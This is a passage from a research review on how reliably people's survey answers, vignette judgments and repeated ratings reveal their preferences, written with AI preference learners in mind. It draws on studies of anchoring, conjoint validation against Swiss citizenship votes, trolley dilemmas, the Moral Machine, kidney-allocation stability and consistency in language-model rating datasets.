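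For rent, the average midpoint was 42% of the way up the full range (about €1,036) after the low suggestions and 49% (about €1,092) after the high ones. For commuting distance, the figures were 40% and 45%. These shifts are modest. Because the researchers fixed both suggestions in advance, the experiment doesn't show whether adapting the second one to the person's answer would make the shifts larger or smaller.

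As part of the procedure, the analyst checks that the midpoint fits with the points on either side of it. Sun and colleagues point out that this check can't detect anchoring if the whole curve has shifted, because the points will still fit together. A learner that tests whether someone's answers agree with one another has the same weakness.

When people heard no suggestion, their average midpoints were 43% for rent and 41% for distance, between those of the two anchored groups. After one low and one high suggestion, the averages were 45% or 46% for rent and 39% or 40% for distance, depending on the order. The distance averages were no higher than after two low suggestions. Since nobody knows the correct midpoint, these results don't show which group gave the most faithful answers.

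### Adaptive surveys that predict purchases

Adaptive questions can still predict behaviour well. The best evidence comes from market research, where researchers can compare people's survey answers with choices that have real consequences for them. In a standard choice-based survey, people choose repeatedly among products with different features and prices. A fixed survey doesn't adjust to individual tastes, so it shows many people products they would never consider.

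The most widely used adaptive alternative, which Richard Johnson and Bryan Orme introduced in 2007, first lets each person design her ideal product, with a price attached to every feature. The software then shows her variations and asks which ones she would consider, and which features she insists on or rules out. The remaining products go into a knockout tournament, where the choices in later rounds tend to be close.

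Earlier studies found that adaptive surveys, which base follow-up questions on earlier answers, predict choices better than fixed surveys when neither has real consequences for the participants. Market researchers have since run four experiments that also included surveys with real consequences, in which people's answers could determine what they received. The products ranged from pizza menus to fitness trackers. The adaptive survey without real consequences predicted actual choices about as well as the fixed survey with them. The adaptive survey with real consequences predicted best but took the longest. The fixed surveys, but not the adaptive ones, exaggerated the highest prices people would pay.

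These results are compatible with anchoring. To predict which product someone will pick, a learner has to get the differences in value between products right, and an influence that raises the person's value for all of them equally won't change the choice. The bias from selecting near-ties may also matter less, since people only had to choose. An anchor on the value of an hour does more harm to the travel assistant, because it changes the tradeoff between price and time in every recommendation.

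Where the questions lead probably also matters. Johnson and Orme's method moves towards products that the person might really buy, so its choices between closely matched options increasingly resemble the choice it has to predict. A learner that selects questions only for the information they provide may move away from that choice, towards trades such as $1,500 for 60 hours.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the questions. The adaptive survey was also longer and more varied, and people enjoyed it more, any of which could have improved their answers.

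## Vignette studies: do judgments of hypothetical and odd situations match real choices?

The adaptive surveys that predicted purchases well asked about things people can buy. Many of a learner's queries describe situations the person has never faced, so there is no purchase to compare with her answer. Social scientists have asked questions like these for decades, mostly in two formats. A vignette is a short description of a hypothetical situation that a respondent judges. A conjoint experiment puts the same information in a table, usually with two cases side by side and one row for each feature. In both formats, the researcher draws the features at random. The average difference in answers between cases with and without a feature then measures how much that feature matters to people.

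A preference learner's query looks much like a conjoint task, except that an algorithm picks the features. In both, people may answer a realistic hypothetical question differently from how they would act, and an implausible question may change their answers in yet another way.

### Swiss citizenship votes

Hypothetical answers are hard to check against behaviour because researchers rarely know what people were responding to when they acted. A sales record shows what someone bought, but not which feature persuaded them. Swiss citizenship referendums were an unusual exception. Until 2003, some municipalities voted on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin, years in Switzerland, language skills and degree of integration, and then voted in secret. *Validating vignette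 and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes as a benchmark for hypothetical answers.

In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and showed them invented applicants who varied on the same seven features. The main analysis covers people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Each person completed ten tasks in one of five formats. In four of the formats, people read about one or two applicants at a time, in either paragraphs or a table, and accepted or rejected each one. The format with a single paragraph was the closest to the leaflet. In the fifth format, people saw two applicants in a table and had to say which one they preferred.

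Country of origin had by far the largest effect on the real votes. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than to reject similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points, while sex, age and years in the country made almost no difference. The table shows how far each format's estimates were from the real effects, across 21 comparisons. The last column compares each real applicant's chance of rejection as predicted from the survey with the chance predicted from the votes.

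| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Two paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| One paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Forced choice, university students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

The average errors make the weaker formats look better than they were, because most of the real effects were close to zero. A survey in which respondents accepted everyone would find no effects and still be nearly right about most of them. The single paragraph was off by only 4 points on average, but even though it looked like the real decision, it detected no reliable penalty for any country of origin, which was the main effect to find.

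Hainmueller and colleagues think people made more effort when they saw two applicants at once. When respondents read about one applicant at a time in a paragraph, 72% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw pairs in a table. People in the paired formats also spent about 60% longer on the task. But they saw 20 applicants instead of 10, which weakens this evidence, because they had twice as many chances to reject someone and spent less time on each applicant.

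The forced choice reproduced the penalty for origin but overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points, possibly because many respondents would have accepted both applicants. More than half of those who saw the ordinary paired table accepted every applicant. A forced choice makes such people look for a reason to prefer one applicant, and length of residence is a respectable reason even for someone who would ignore it when voting.

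The setting made it easier for the survey to match real votes. The leaflet contained most of what voters knew about an applicant, so the researchers could copy it. Respondents had made the same kind of decision before, and a single strong influence is easier to recover than several weak ones. But the survey came more than ten years after the votes, and people might have been expected to hide their prejudices. Nobody knows how the students and staff would have voted, so their poor result doesn't show that their answers would have differed from their votes.

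Even the best format predicted that voters would reject only 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. This error in the overall rate matters little to a learner that only ranks options, but a lot to one that has to decide whether an option is acceptable at all. Because the ballots were secret, the study could compare only group averages. It shows that a good survey can recover what influenced voters in general, but not whether a particular person's answers match her own vote, which is what matters to a learner serving a single person.

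### A dilemma with live mice

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared each student's hypothetical answers with their behaviour. Students at Ghent University first judged ten trolley-style dilemmas, rating from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save more. One to two weeks later, each student came to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. In fact, the machine gave no shocks.

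Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% let the timer run out. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation, and 34% of them said they wouldn't press the button. So the hypothetical question roughly doubled the share of people who looked like deontologists.

The ten earlier ratings also seemed to lose their predictive power in the laboratory. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 among students who read about the mice, but by 1.35 among those who saw them, a result statistically indistinguishable from no effect. However, students who had approved more of sacrificing one to save many had fewer doubts about their real decision and felt less uncomfortable making it.

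The article drew four published commentaries. *Comparing the effects of hypothetical moral preferences on real-life and hypothetical behavior* (Evans and Brandt, 2019) tested whether the ratings were related differently to real and hypothetical choices, and found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the experiment was far too small for that test, but they still lean towards thinking that the relationship is weaker for real choices. The figures in the original article imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real dilemma. The ratings might therefore be useless for predicting real choices, or they might predict them as well as they predict hypothetical ones.

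In another commentary, Plunkett and Greene took the difference between each student's ratings of acting and of not acting, and found that it was weakly associated with the student's real choice. Bostyn and Roets object that the two ratings measure independent things, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) noted that they had run real-life versions of the trolley problem several years earlier, including one in which participants' decisions affected how many extra meals a charity project gave to children. They also worried that Bostyn's participants had seen through the deception. On average, the students in the laboratory thought there was a 55% chance that no shock would come, so many doubted that the choice was real. But leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results, and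 most students said they felt very uncomfortable.

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas as a reasonable way to study how people judge the choices of others. They argued that few people will ever have to make such a choice, but everyone judges those who do. The same defence could also be made for using hypothetical questions to train a learner on what people endorse. For that purpose, a considered answer on paper may be at least as good a guide as a button pressed within 20 seconds while an experimenter watches.

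The timing of the questions could also explain part of the results. The 83 students read about the mice after finishing the ten trolley dilemmas, while the others had a gap of at least a week. Answers to moral dilemmas are prone to order effects, and people who have just answered ten similar questions may try to be consistent. That could have strengthened the link between the ratings and the hypothetical choice, and might have raised the number of refusals. To rule this out, both groups would need the same gap.

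The difference in refusals is still the firmer of the two findings, and other studies have found differences in the same direction. Bostyn and colleagues cite virtual-reality experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several than when they answered on paper. They also cite a 2012 experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people were more willing to harm someone for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

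### Contradictory profiles and long tables

Randomly generated cases, unlike the trolley problem, are usually strange because their parts don't fit together. When researchers draw features independently, they get profiles such as refugees from France and doctors who never went to medical school. Many researchers exclude these profiles because they worry respondents will get confused or stop taking the survey seriously. A learner that invents its own queries will produce similar contradictions unless something like ReQueST's realism term constrains it.

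Political scientists have tested this fear with an eye tracker, which records where on a screen someone is looking. They showed 147 people, about two-thirds of them students, 60 pairs of political candidates and 60 pairs of immigrants, and asked them to choose one from each pair. Some sets of pairs contained no odd combinations of traits, while others contained unusual ones, such as a female construction worker, or nonsensical ones, such as an untrained doctor. In the oddest sets, each profile had a more than 70% chance of containing at least one odd combination.

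People looked at the tables about as much whether or not the profiles made sense. The effects on overall attention were below 0.04 standard deviations, and social scientists conventionally call even an effect of 0.2 small. Odd combinations hardly changed how much each feature influenced people's choices, and seeing many of them didn't make people less attentive later.

A likely explanation is that respondents judge the features one at a time. Someone who gives an immigrant credit for being a doctor, and then marks him down for his education, may never notice that the two conflict. This is reassuring about effort, but attentive and consistent answers could still be wrong if people who meet a real candidate or immigrant form a picture of the whole person. The experiment had no real choices to compare the answers with. Its participants also received $20 and knew that a machine was tracking their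 eyes, so they probably concentrated harder than most survey respondents.

*Using eye tracking to understand decision making in conjoint experiments* (2021) found that people's choices stayed fairly stable as tables grew to include more features and profiles. People coped by concentrating on the features that mattered most to them and skipping others. Political scientists have also found that the burden on respondents doesn't grow much with the number of tasks.

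Skipping minor features is harmless when the major ones decide the choice. It may do more harm at a near-tie, where the selection rule has found options whose major features cancel out. If the traveller looks only at price and journey time, and the learner has balanced those two against each other, something other than the legroom listed further down the table will probably decide her answer. These experiments drew their features at random, so most of the choices weren't especially close, and we can't tell from them whether people would stay attentive through 60 near-ties in a row.

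### How the mix of cases changes the result

A survey can mislead even if every answer in it is faithful. The usual summary of a conjoint experiment is the average effect of changing one feature, such as a candidate's sex. As de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, point out, this average depends on which other features the candidates had:

average effect = Σ (effect of the change, given the rest of the profile) × (share of profiles like that)

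The sum covers every combination of the profile's other details. Most researchers make all the combinations equally common. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed five years of articles in political science journals and found that 88% of them did this.

Suppose making a flight four hours faster raises the chance that a traveller picks it by 30 percentage points if it leaves at noon, but has no effect if it leaves at six in the morning. If a survey shows her equal numbers of noon and six o'clock flights, the average effect is 15 points. If nine in ten of the flights she can actually book leave at noon and the rest leave at six, the average is 27 points. Both averages are correct, and she has answered every question faithfully, but only the second describes the choices she will face.

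The gap between the two averages is

gap = Σ (effect, given the rest of the profile) × (real share − survey share)

For the flights, this gives 30 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 12 points. The gap disappears if the survey uses the real mix. It also disappears if the effect is the same in every profile, because the differences in shares add up to zero.

De la Cuesta and colleagues applied this to a 2019 experiment by Yoshikuni Ono and Barry Burden, in which 1,583 people chose between invented candidates. In races for Congress, being a woman seemed to make no difference (an estimated −0.09 percentage points). But two-thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with only 3 of the 296 real Republican legislators. When de la Cuesta and colleagues instead averaged over the characteristics of real members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates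 and helped Democratic ones. For presidential candidates, this change made little difference, because the effect of a candidate's sex hardly depended on their other characteristics.

Even if researchers exclude impossible profiles, rare ones can still appear far too often. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend drawing profiles in their real proportions. If that isn't feasible, researchers can estimate how the features interact and reweight the results afterwards, though this makes the estimates less precise. When there is no real population to copy, as with situations nobody has yet met, de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest comparing the results under several plausible mixes. Hainmueller and colleagues had already taken a step towards realistic proportions by making some of their invented Swiss applicants more common than others, which is another reason their survey came close to the votes.

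This result is in some tension with the eye-tracking experiment. If people always judged features one at a time, the effect of one feature wouldn't depend on the others, and the mix wouldn't matter. The races for Congress show that the mix sometimes does matter. So a learner has to check for interactions in the preferences it is learning before it can tell whether its mix of queries is harmful. An adaptive learner has a further difficulty, because its selection rule determines the mix and gives each person a different one.

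### Forced choices and the Moral Machine

The best-known collection of stylised moral cases comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Users chose which of two outcomes the car should bring about in an unavoidable accident. The victims differed in up to nine ways, including their number, age, sex, fitness and social status. About 2.3 million people made 40 million of these choices. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported strong preferences for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also found weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high status.

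Moral Machine users could not ask the car to ignore who the victims were. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, asking about one characteristic at a time. About half the respondents had to choose which group a car should save, and their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

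If a learner pooled the forced answers, the logistic formula would turn 87.7% into a difference of about two units of u, which is a strong preference. Yet almost nobody wanted a car that acted on it. Most respondents probably thought that sex shouldn't count, but leaned the same way when they had to choose. The formula gives the same result whether people share a way of breaking ties or a conviction. Bigman and Gray suggest imagining the same experiment with black and white victims. It might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want cars to discriminate by race.

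Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, raised two objections. The first concerns wording. Bigman and Gray's first two options were worded in terms of whom the car should kill, but the third only in terms of treating lives equally, which sounds better than killing people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a second survey, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering people's characteristics. Most people still chose it when those at risk differed in sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. With the new wording, 53.1% preferred to save people who were obeying the law.

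The second objection rests on data from the Moral Machine itself. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with sliders to say how much each characteristic should count, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the midpoint for sex, fitness and two other characteristics that had mattered little in the forced choices. For age, it was not the midpoint, and users still favoured the young. The sliders clearly contradicted the forced choices only for social status, where users had tended to save people of high status but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

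The slider answers were not fully independent of the forced choices. Each slider started at the website's estimate of that user's preference, so anchoring could have kept it close to the earlier answers. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked separately at sliders that users had moved, but these can still end up too near their starting points. Users had also just made 13 forced choices and may have wanted to be consistent with them. The evidence on age therefore remains divided. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while most slider users did not.

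When a study adds a third option, it can also be unclear what people mean by choosing it. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "equal" treatment doesn't settle what a car should do. Suppose it is heading for a woman and can only save her by swerving into a man. It could choose at random, which gives both the same chance, or stay on course, which ignores their sex but kills the woman. Paulo and colleagues offered people different versions of the third option and found that impartiality was the main preference, and that the most popular way to apply it was to stay on course rather than choose at random. A learner that recorded only a vote for equality would have had to guess which version people meant, and several earlier researchers had guessed random choice.

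### Which kinds of oddness matter

The evidence that odd situations change people's judgments is strongest for two kinds of oddness, neither of which depends on people being confused. An unrealistic mix of cases changes a feature's average effect whenever that effect depends on the other features. Leaving out the options people actually want also changes their answers, sometimes drastically. Contradictory combinations of familiar features, which researchers have worried about most, seem to do little harm to attention or effort.

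It is less clear what happens when a query takes a familiar feature far beyond its usual range, such as a flight that costs $1,500 more and saves 60 hours. The eye-tracking experiment combined ordinary features in unusual ways, but it didn't take any of them to such extremes. The mouse experiment doesn't isolate the effect of strangeness either, because both groups faced the same strange dilemma and differed in whether it seemed real.

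*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) draws on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological account of how intentions lead to actions. According to this theory, what people say they would do is a poorer guide to what they do when the personal risk is high or they have little control over the outcome. Someone choosing a flight faces little risk and has full control, while someone in a trolley problem faces more risk and has less control. But the theory is about intentions in general, and a comparison of these two cases could not separate the effect of risk from the effects of familiarity and moral weight.

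These studies also don't show whether strangeness only adds random error to people's answers or makes them fall back on a shared tie-breaker, as the forced choices between men and women seem to have done. Telling these apart would require an experiment that varies strangeness and closeness separately, then lets people say which answers they stand by.

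## Studies that put the same question to the same person again

When the same person answers the same question several times, random error makes her answers vary, while a shared tie-breaker that she always applies produces the same answer each time. Split-sample experiments can't separate the two within one person, because they compare groups of people who each answer once.

Researchers usually summarise repeated answers as response stability:

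response stability = times she gave her most frequent answer / times she answered the question

Suppose the travel assistant asks the traveller ten times whether she would pay $100 to save four hours, and she picks the faster flight eight times. Her stability is 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would usually score higher, because tosses seldom split evenly. Coin-tossers would average about 66% over six repetitions, 62% over ten and 59% over twenty. Changes are also more common than the score suggests. If she has an 80% chance of picking the faster flight each time, any two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

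Asking the same question again can show that an answer changed, but not why. Someone who picks a different flight when a travel app repeats a question may have tapped the wrong one, been in more of a hurry on one of the days, or thought it over and decided that her time is worth more than she had assumed. Only the first is clearly an error. A regular habit can also look like noise. If the app randomly swaps the flights' positions and she always takes the one on the left when the choice is close, her answers to close choices will look random.

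### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. This work prompted the simulations of changing moral preferences described earlier. They ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks and 60 pairs of patients per session. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the answers of those who responded to at least half the questions (19 and 52 people). The patients in the second study differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity.

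Six pairs came back in every session, and in the second study they came back twice per session. Each time, the software shuffled the order of the features and which patient was on the left. The researchers designed three of the pairs to be easy and three to divide people. These are the results of the second study:

| Repeated pair | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
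|---|---|---|
| Easy, first | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy, second | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy, third | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial, first | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial, second | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial, third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the first study, only one of the three supposedly controversial pairs divided people, and stability on that pair was 89.7%. By these figures, people departed from their usual answer to a controversial pair 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who found that 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment on trolley-style dilemmas.

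Participants split almost evenly on the second controversial pair, but their average stability was 86%. If everyone had been tossing a coin, it would have been about 59%, so most people must have clearly favoured one patient while disagreeing with each other about which. Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

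Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. People took 11 to 14 seconds on average when they changed from their usual answer to a controversial pair, compared with 9 or 10 when they gave it. The amount of information on the screen doesn't explain much either. One easy pair differed on five features, as the controversial pairs did, yet its stability was 99%.

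Stability depended more on how close the choice was for the person. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then used those weights to score each patient. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (rank correlation 0.54).

### Close calls are the least stable

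A larger study by many of the same researchers examined this link more closely. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) invited people to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only this group. Each patient had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In two of those pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four were evenly balanced, with either two or four features favouring each patient.

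On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most stable on the two lopsided pairs. Keswani and colleagues then measured how difficult each pair was for each person:

difficulty = −|Σ weight of feature × (patient A's value − patient B's value)|

They estimated the weights from the person's answers to the unrepeated pairs. A difficulty of zero means the two patients have equal scores, so the pair lies on the person's decision boundary, where the fitted model switches from one patient to the other. More negative numbers mean easier choices. Stability was about four percentage points lower for each unit closer to the boundary.

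A difficulty of zero means a predicted probability of 50%. Uncertainty sampling selects for such pairs, and so does information gain once the estimate is narrow. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult pairs are the most informative about the decision boundary but also the least stable. Most of the pairs in both studies were drawn at random. People would probably change their answers more often if a learner replaced those pairs with the closest calls it could find.

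Random changes aren't necessarily a problem, since they tend to cancel out as answers accumulate. The kidney studies can't show whether close calls also push answers in one direction, because the patients' positions and the features were shuffled each time, which would cancel out most biases of that kind. They do show that people's preferences on close calls are weak enough for small influences to change the answer.

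The link between difficulty and instability could be partly an artefact. Fitting the logistic formula gives small weights to anyone who answers inconsistently, and small weights make every pair look close. Unstable people would then seem to face harder choices even if they didn't. But Boerstler and colleagues still found the link after rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, which removes this effect. In the 2025 study, answers to the lopsided pairs were also more stable for the group as a whole, and that comparison doesn't depend on anyone's fitted weights.

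### Drift between sessions

Changes in single answers might average out over a whole session, so both teams also checked whether a person's overall way of deciding stayed the same. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person on different days agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people.

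Much of the disagreement came from the models, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine exactly how someone decides. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues invented a respondent who always followed the same rules. Models trained on different sessions with this respondent agreed only 89% of the time, so more than half of the 20-point disagreement would have appeared even if people had been perfectly consistent. The researchers take the remaining nine points as evidence that people changed how they decide. But noise could account for those points, because agreement would also fall below 89% for someone who always gave each factor the same weight but answered close calls inconsistently.

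The 2025 study has better evidence of drift. Agreement between a person's session models fell as the time between sessions grew. The trend was weak, with a correlation of −0.12, but noise that was equally strong every day wouldn't produce one.

Keswani and colleagues also divided people at the median on both kinds of stability. This put 147 people in a group with stable answers and stable models, and 153 in a group with neither. They then trained a small neural network on each person's answers, and the error rate on new questions was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points when they trained GPT-2, a language model, on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 did worse than the small networks for every group.

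Some of this gap is inevitable, since no model can predict random answers. Testing models on sessions after the one they were trained on was more informative. For the unstable group, error grew with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Constant noise would have made the error high from the start, but wouldn't have caused it to grow.

### Noise or a change of mind

Even if a preference has drifted, it is not obvious which version a learner should follow. People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case the later ones are. Giving more weight to recent answers makes sense only under the second explanation. If the first is right, the learner will learn the shortcut.

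Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this, even over several sessions, because they don't include people's reasons. They would count a change that comes from reflection as legitimate and ignore one that comes from fatigue or a lapse of attention, but the two can look the same in practice.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares the labels people gave the same texts before and after a long job identifying attempts at social influence. If the job made them better at the task, a changed label may be a correction, and a quality check that counted it as an inconsistency would penalise them for improving.

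Stable answers don't prove a considered view either. People who finished all five kidney sessions also scored how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these scores and the weights fitted to their choices was largest for people with stable answers, who named more features than their choices seemed to reflect. The difference was only borderline significant, and it didn't appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, it fits the example of the traveller who always picks the cheaper flight to get through the questions.

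### Ratings used to train language models

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two datasets of the kind developers use to align language models with human preferences. They measured how often a person gives the same answer to a question at different times (temporal consistency), when it is worded differently (framing consistency) and when its options are in a different order (order consistency). They also proposed cross-item consistency, which is how strongly a person's answers to different questions about the same value correlate.

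Two ratings on a 100-point scale count as the same if they are within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues take low consistency over time as a sign of non-attitudes and low consistency across framings as a sign of constructed preferences.

Neither dataset was designed for such tests. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people in many countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same reply to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. Since they examined only large differences, these counts don't show how common inconsistency is.

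The cases are also weak evidence of change over time. The whole PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so repeated ratings were usually minutes apart at most. Some may have been simultaneous, because after the opening turn of a conversation people rated two replies from the same model, and a model can produce the same text twice. Several of the 44 cases are replies to mid-conversation remarks, such as a thank-you. Someone who sees two identical replies may assume that one is supposed to be better. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that rating on a scale adds some noise to each person's scores.

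Repeated ratings can be much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two chatbot responses were in form and meaning on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first, though that is a generous margin because one point is a quarter of the scale's range. Judging similarity also depends less on taste than judging quality does.

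The second dataset, *PluriHarms*, is closer to what an active learner would select. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write more than 62,000 requests that someone might make to a chatbot, ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous. An algorithm then picked 150 of them, weighted heavily toward borderline cases, and 100 people rated how harmful each one was from 0 to 100.

Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for different wordings of the same request. They found three such pairs, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of bank executives, but 24% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters may not have seen them that way.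 One reactor request was for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other was for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first averaged 15 points higher, perhaps because it sounds more like sabotage.

### The 13-point gap and the flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child safety or privacy:

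inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random requests. The half of the raters with lower ratios rated requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency goes with more permissive judgments and so isn't neutral noise.

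But the ratio measures variation between different requests, not between repeated answers, and Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and dangerous requests. Suppose a theme contains both harmless questions about children's safety and requests for help in harming children. A rater who gives all of them 90 has a ratio of 0. Another, who gives the harmless questions 10 and the dangerous requests 90, has a much higher ratio and a lower average. Her ratio would be read as inconsistency, even though it comes from telling the requests apart. This could produce a link between high ratios and permissive ratings even if everyone's judgments were stable.

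The 13 points are also the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 7 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this would affect the labels a developer might use by repeatedly drawing five raters and calling a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix gives a lower figure: using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The 18.6% probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 labels, or 18.7%.

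Even 11% would matter to a developer, but the figure depends on which requests are chosen. The algorithm drew 64% of them from the middle of the harm scale, where a shift of a few points can move a request across the cutoff. Ordinary chatbot requests would probably include far fewer borderline cases, so fewer labels would flip. If a learner selected borderline cases, its labels would be at least as sensitive to these shifts as the ones in this dataset.

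Raters' age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, and the theme accounted for over four times as much of the variation as the rater did. These results don't suggest that the problem is a few bad raters who could be screened out. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent ratings, or giving them less weight, would improve a trained model.

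### A weak preference or none

It is tempting to conclude that someone who keeps changing her answer has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a person whose repeated answers agree only about half the time, as coin tosses would, is probably giving non-attitudes. But they also accept that someone who picks A 75% of the time has a weak preference, and the two cases are hard to tell apart by repetition. The chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is

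0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

This agreement rate of 62.5% is only 12.5 points above a coin toss. Their guidelines for routine checks call for at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. With 20 items, each repeated once, chance alone typically shifts the agreement rate by about 11 points up or down, so many people with weak preferences would appear to have none. Yet choosing one option 75% of the time corresponds to a difference of 1.1 units of u, which a learner can estimate and use.

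A better sign of a real preference is that answers respond to changes in the options. If the price of saving four hours drops from $100 to $60, a traveller with a weak preference will pick the faster flight more often, while someone choosing at random won't. Participants in the kidney studies were mostly weighing the patients' features rather than making up answers. They changed their answers to controversial pairs about one time in seven, but hardly ever when one patient had a much stronger claim, and they wavered more when their own scores for the two patients were closer.

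The harm ratings also contain information about the people who gave them. Li and colleagues found that adapting a model to some of a person's ratings made it significantly better at predicting the rest. That couldn't happen if the ratings were random, though some of the improvement may come from habits such as rating everything high.

Boerstler and colleagues also point out that someone who considers two patients equally deserving can follow a stable strategy and still pick a different patient each time. But they add that the patients are not indifferent to the outcome, so a system that helps allocate kidneys should recognise when a person has no preference between two patients instead of treating her latest answer as a decision.

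Some researchers would handle all of this with a richer response model that estimates a separate error rate for each person and each question. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such a model would still fail to distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative only under a particular wording. For example, the person who picks A 75% of the time may be choosing at random with a mild preference for A. Or she may always pick A when she is thinking about fairness and B when she is thinking about cost, and she thinks about fairness three times out of four.

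If the learner repeats the question on random occasions, the two cases look identical. But if it repeats the question right after a series of questions about cost, the first person will still pick A about 75% of the time, while the second will pick B every time. The learner will then infer from this consistency that the second person strongly prefers B.

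## Experiments in which people answered a learner's own questions

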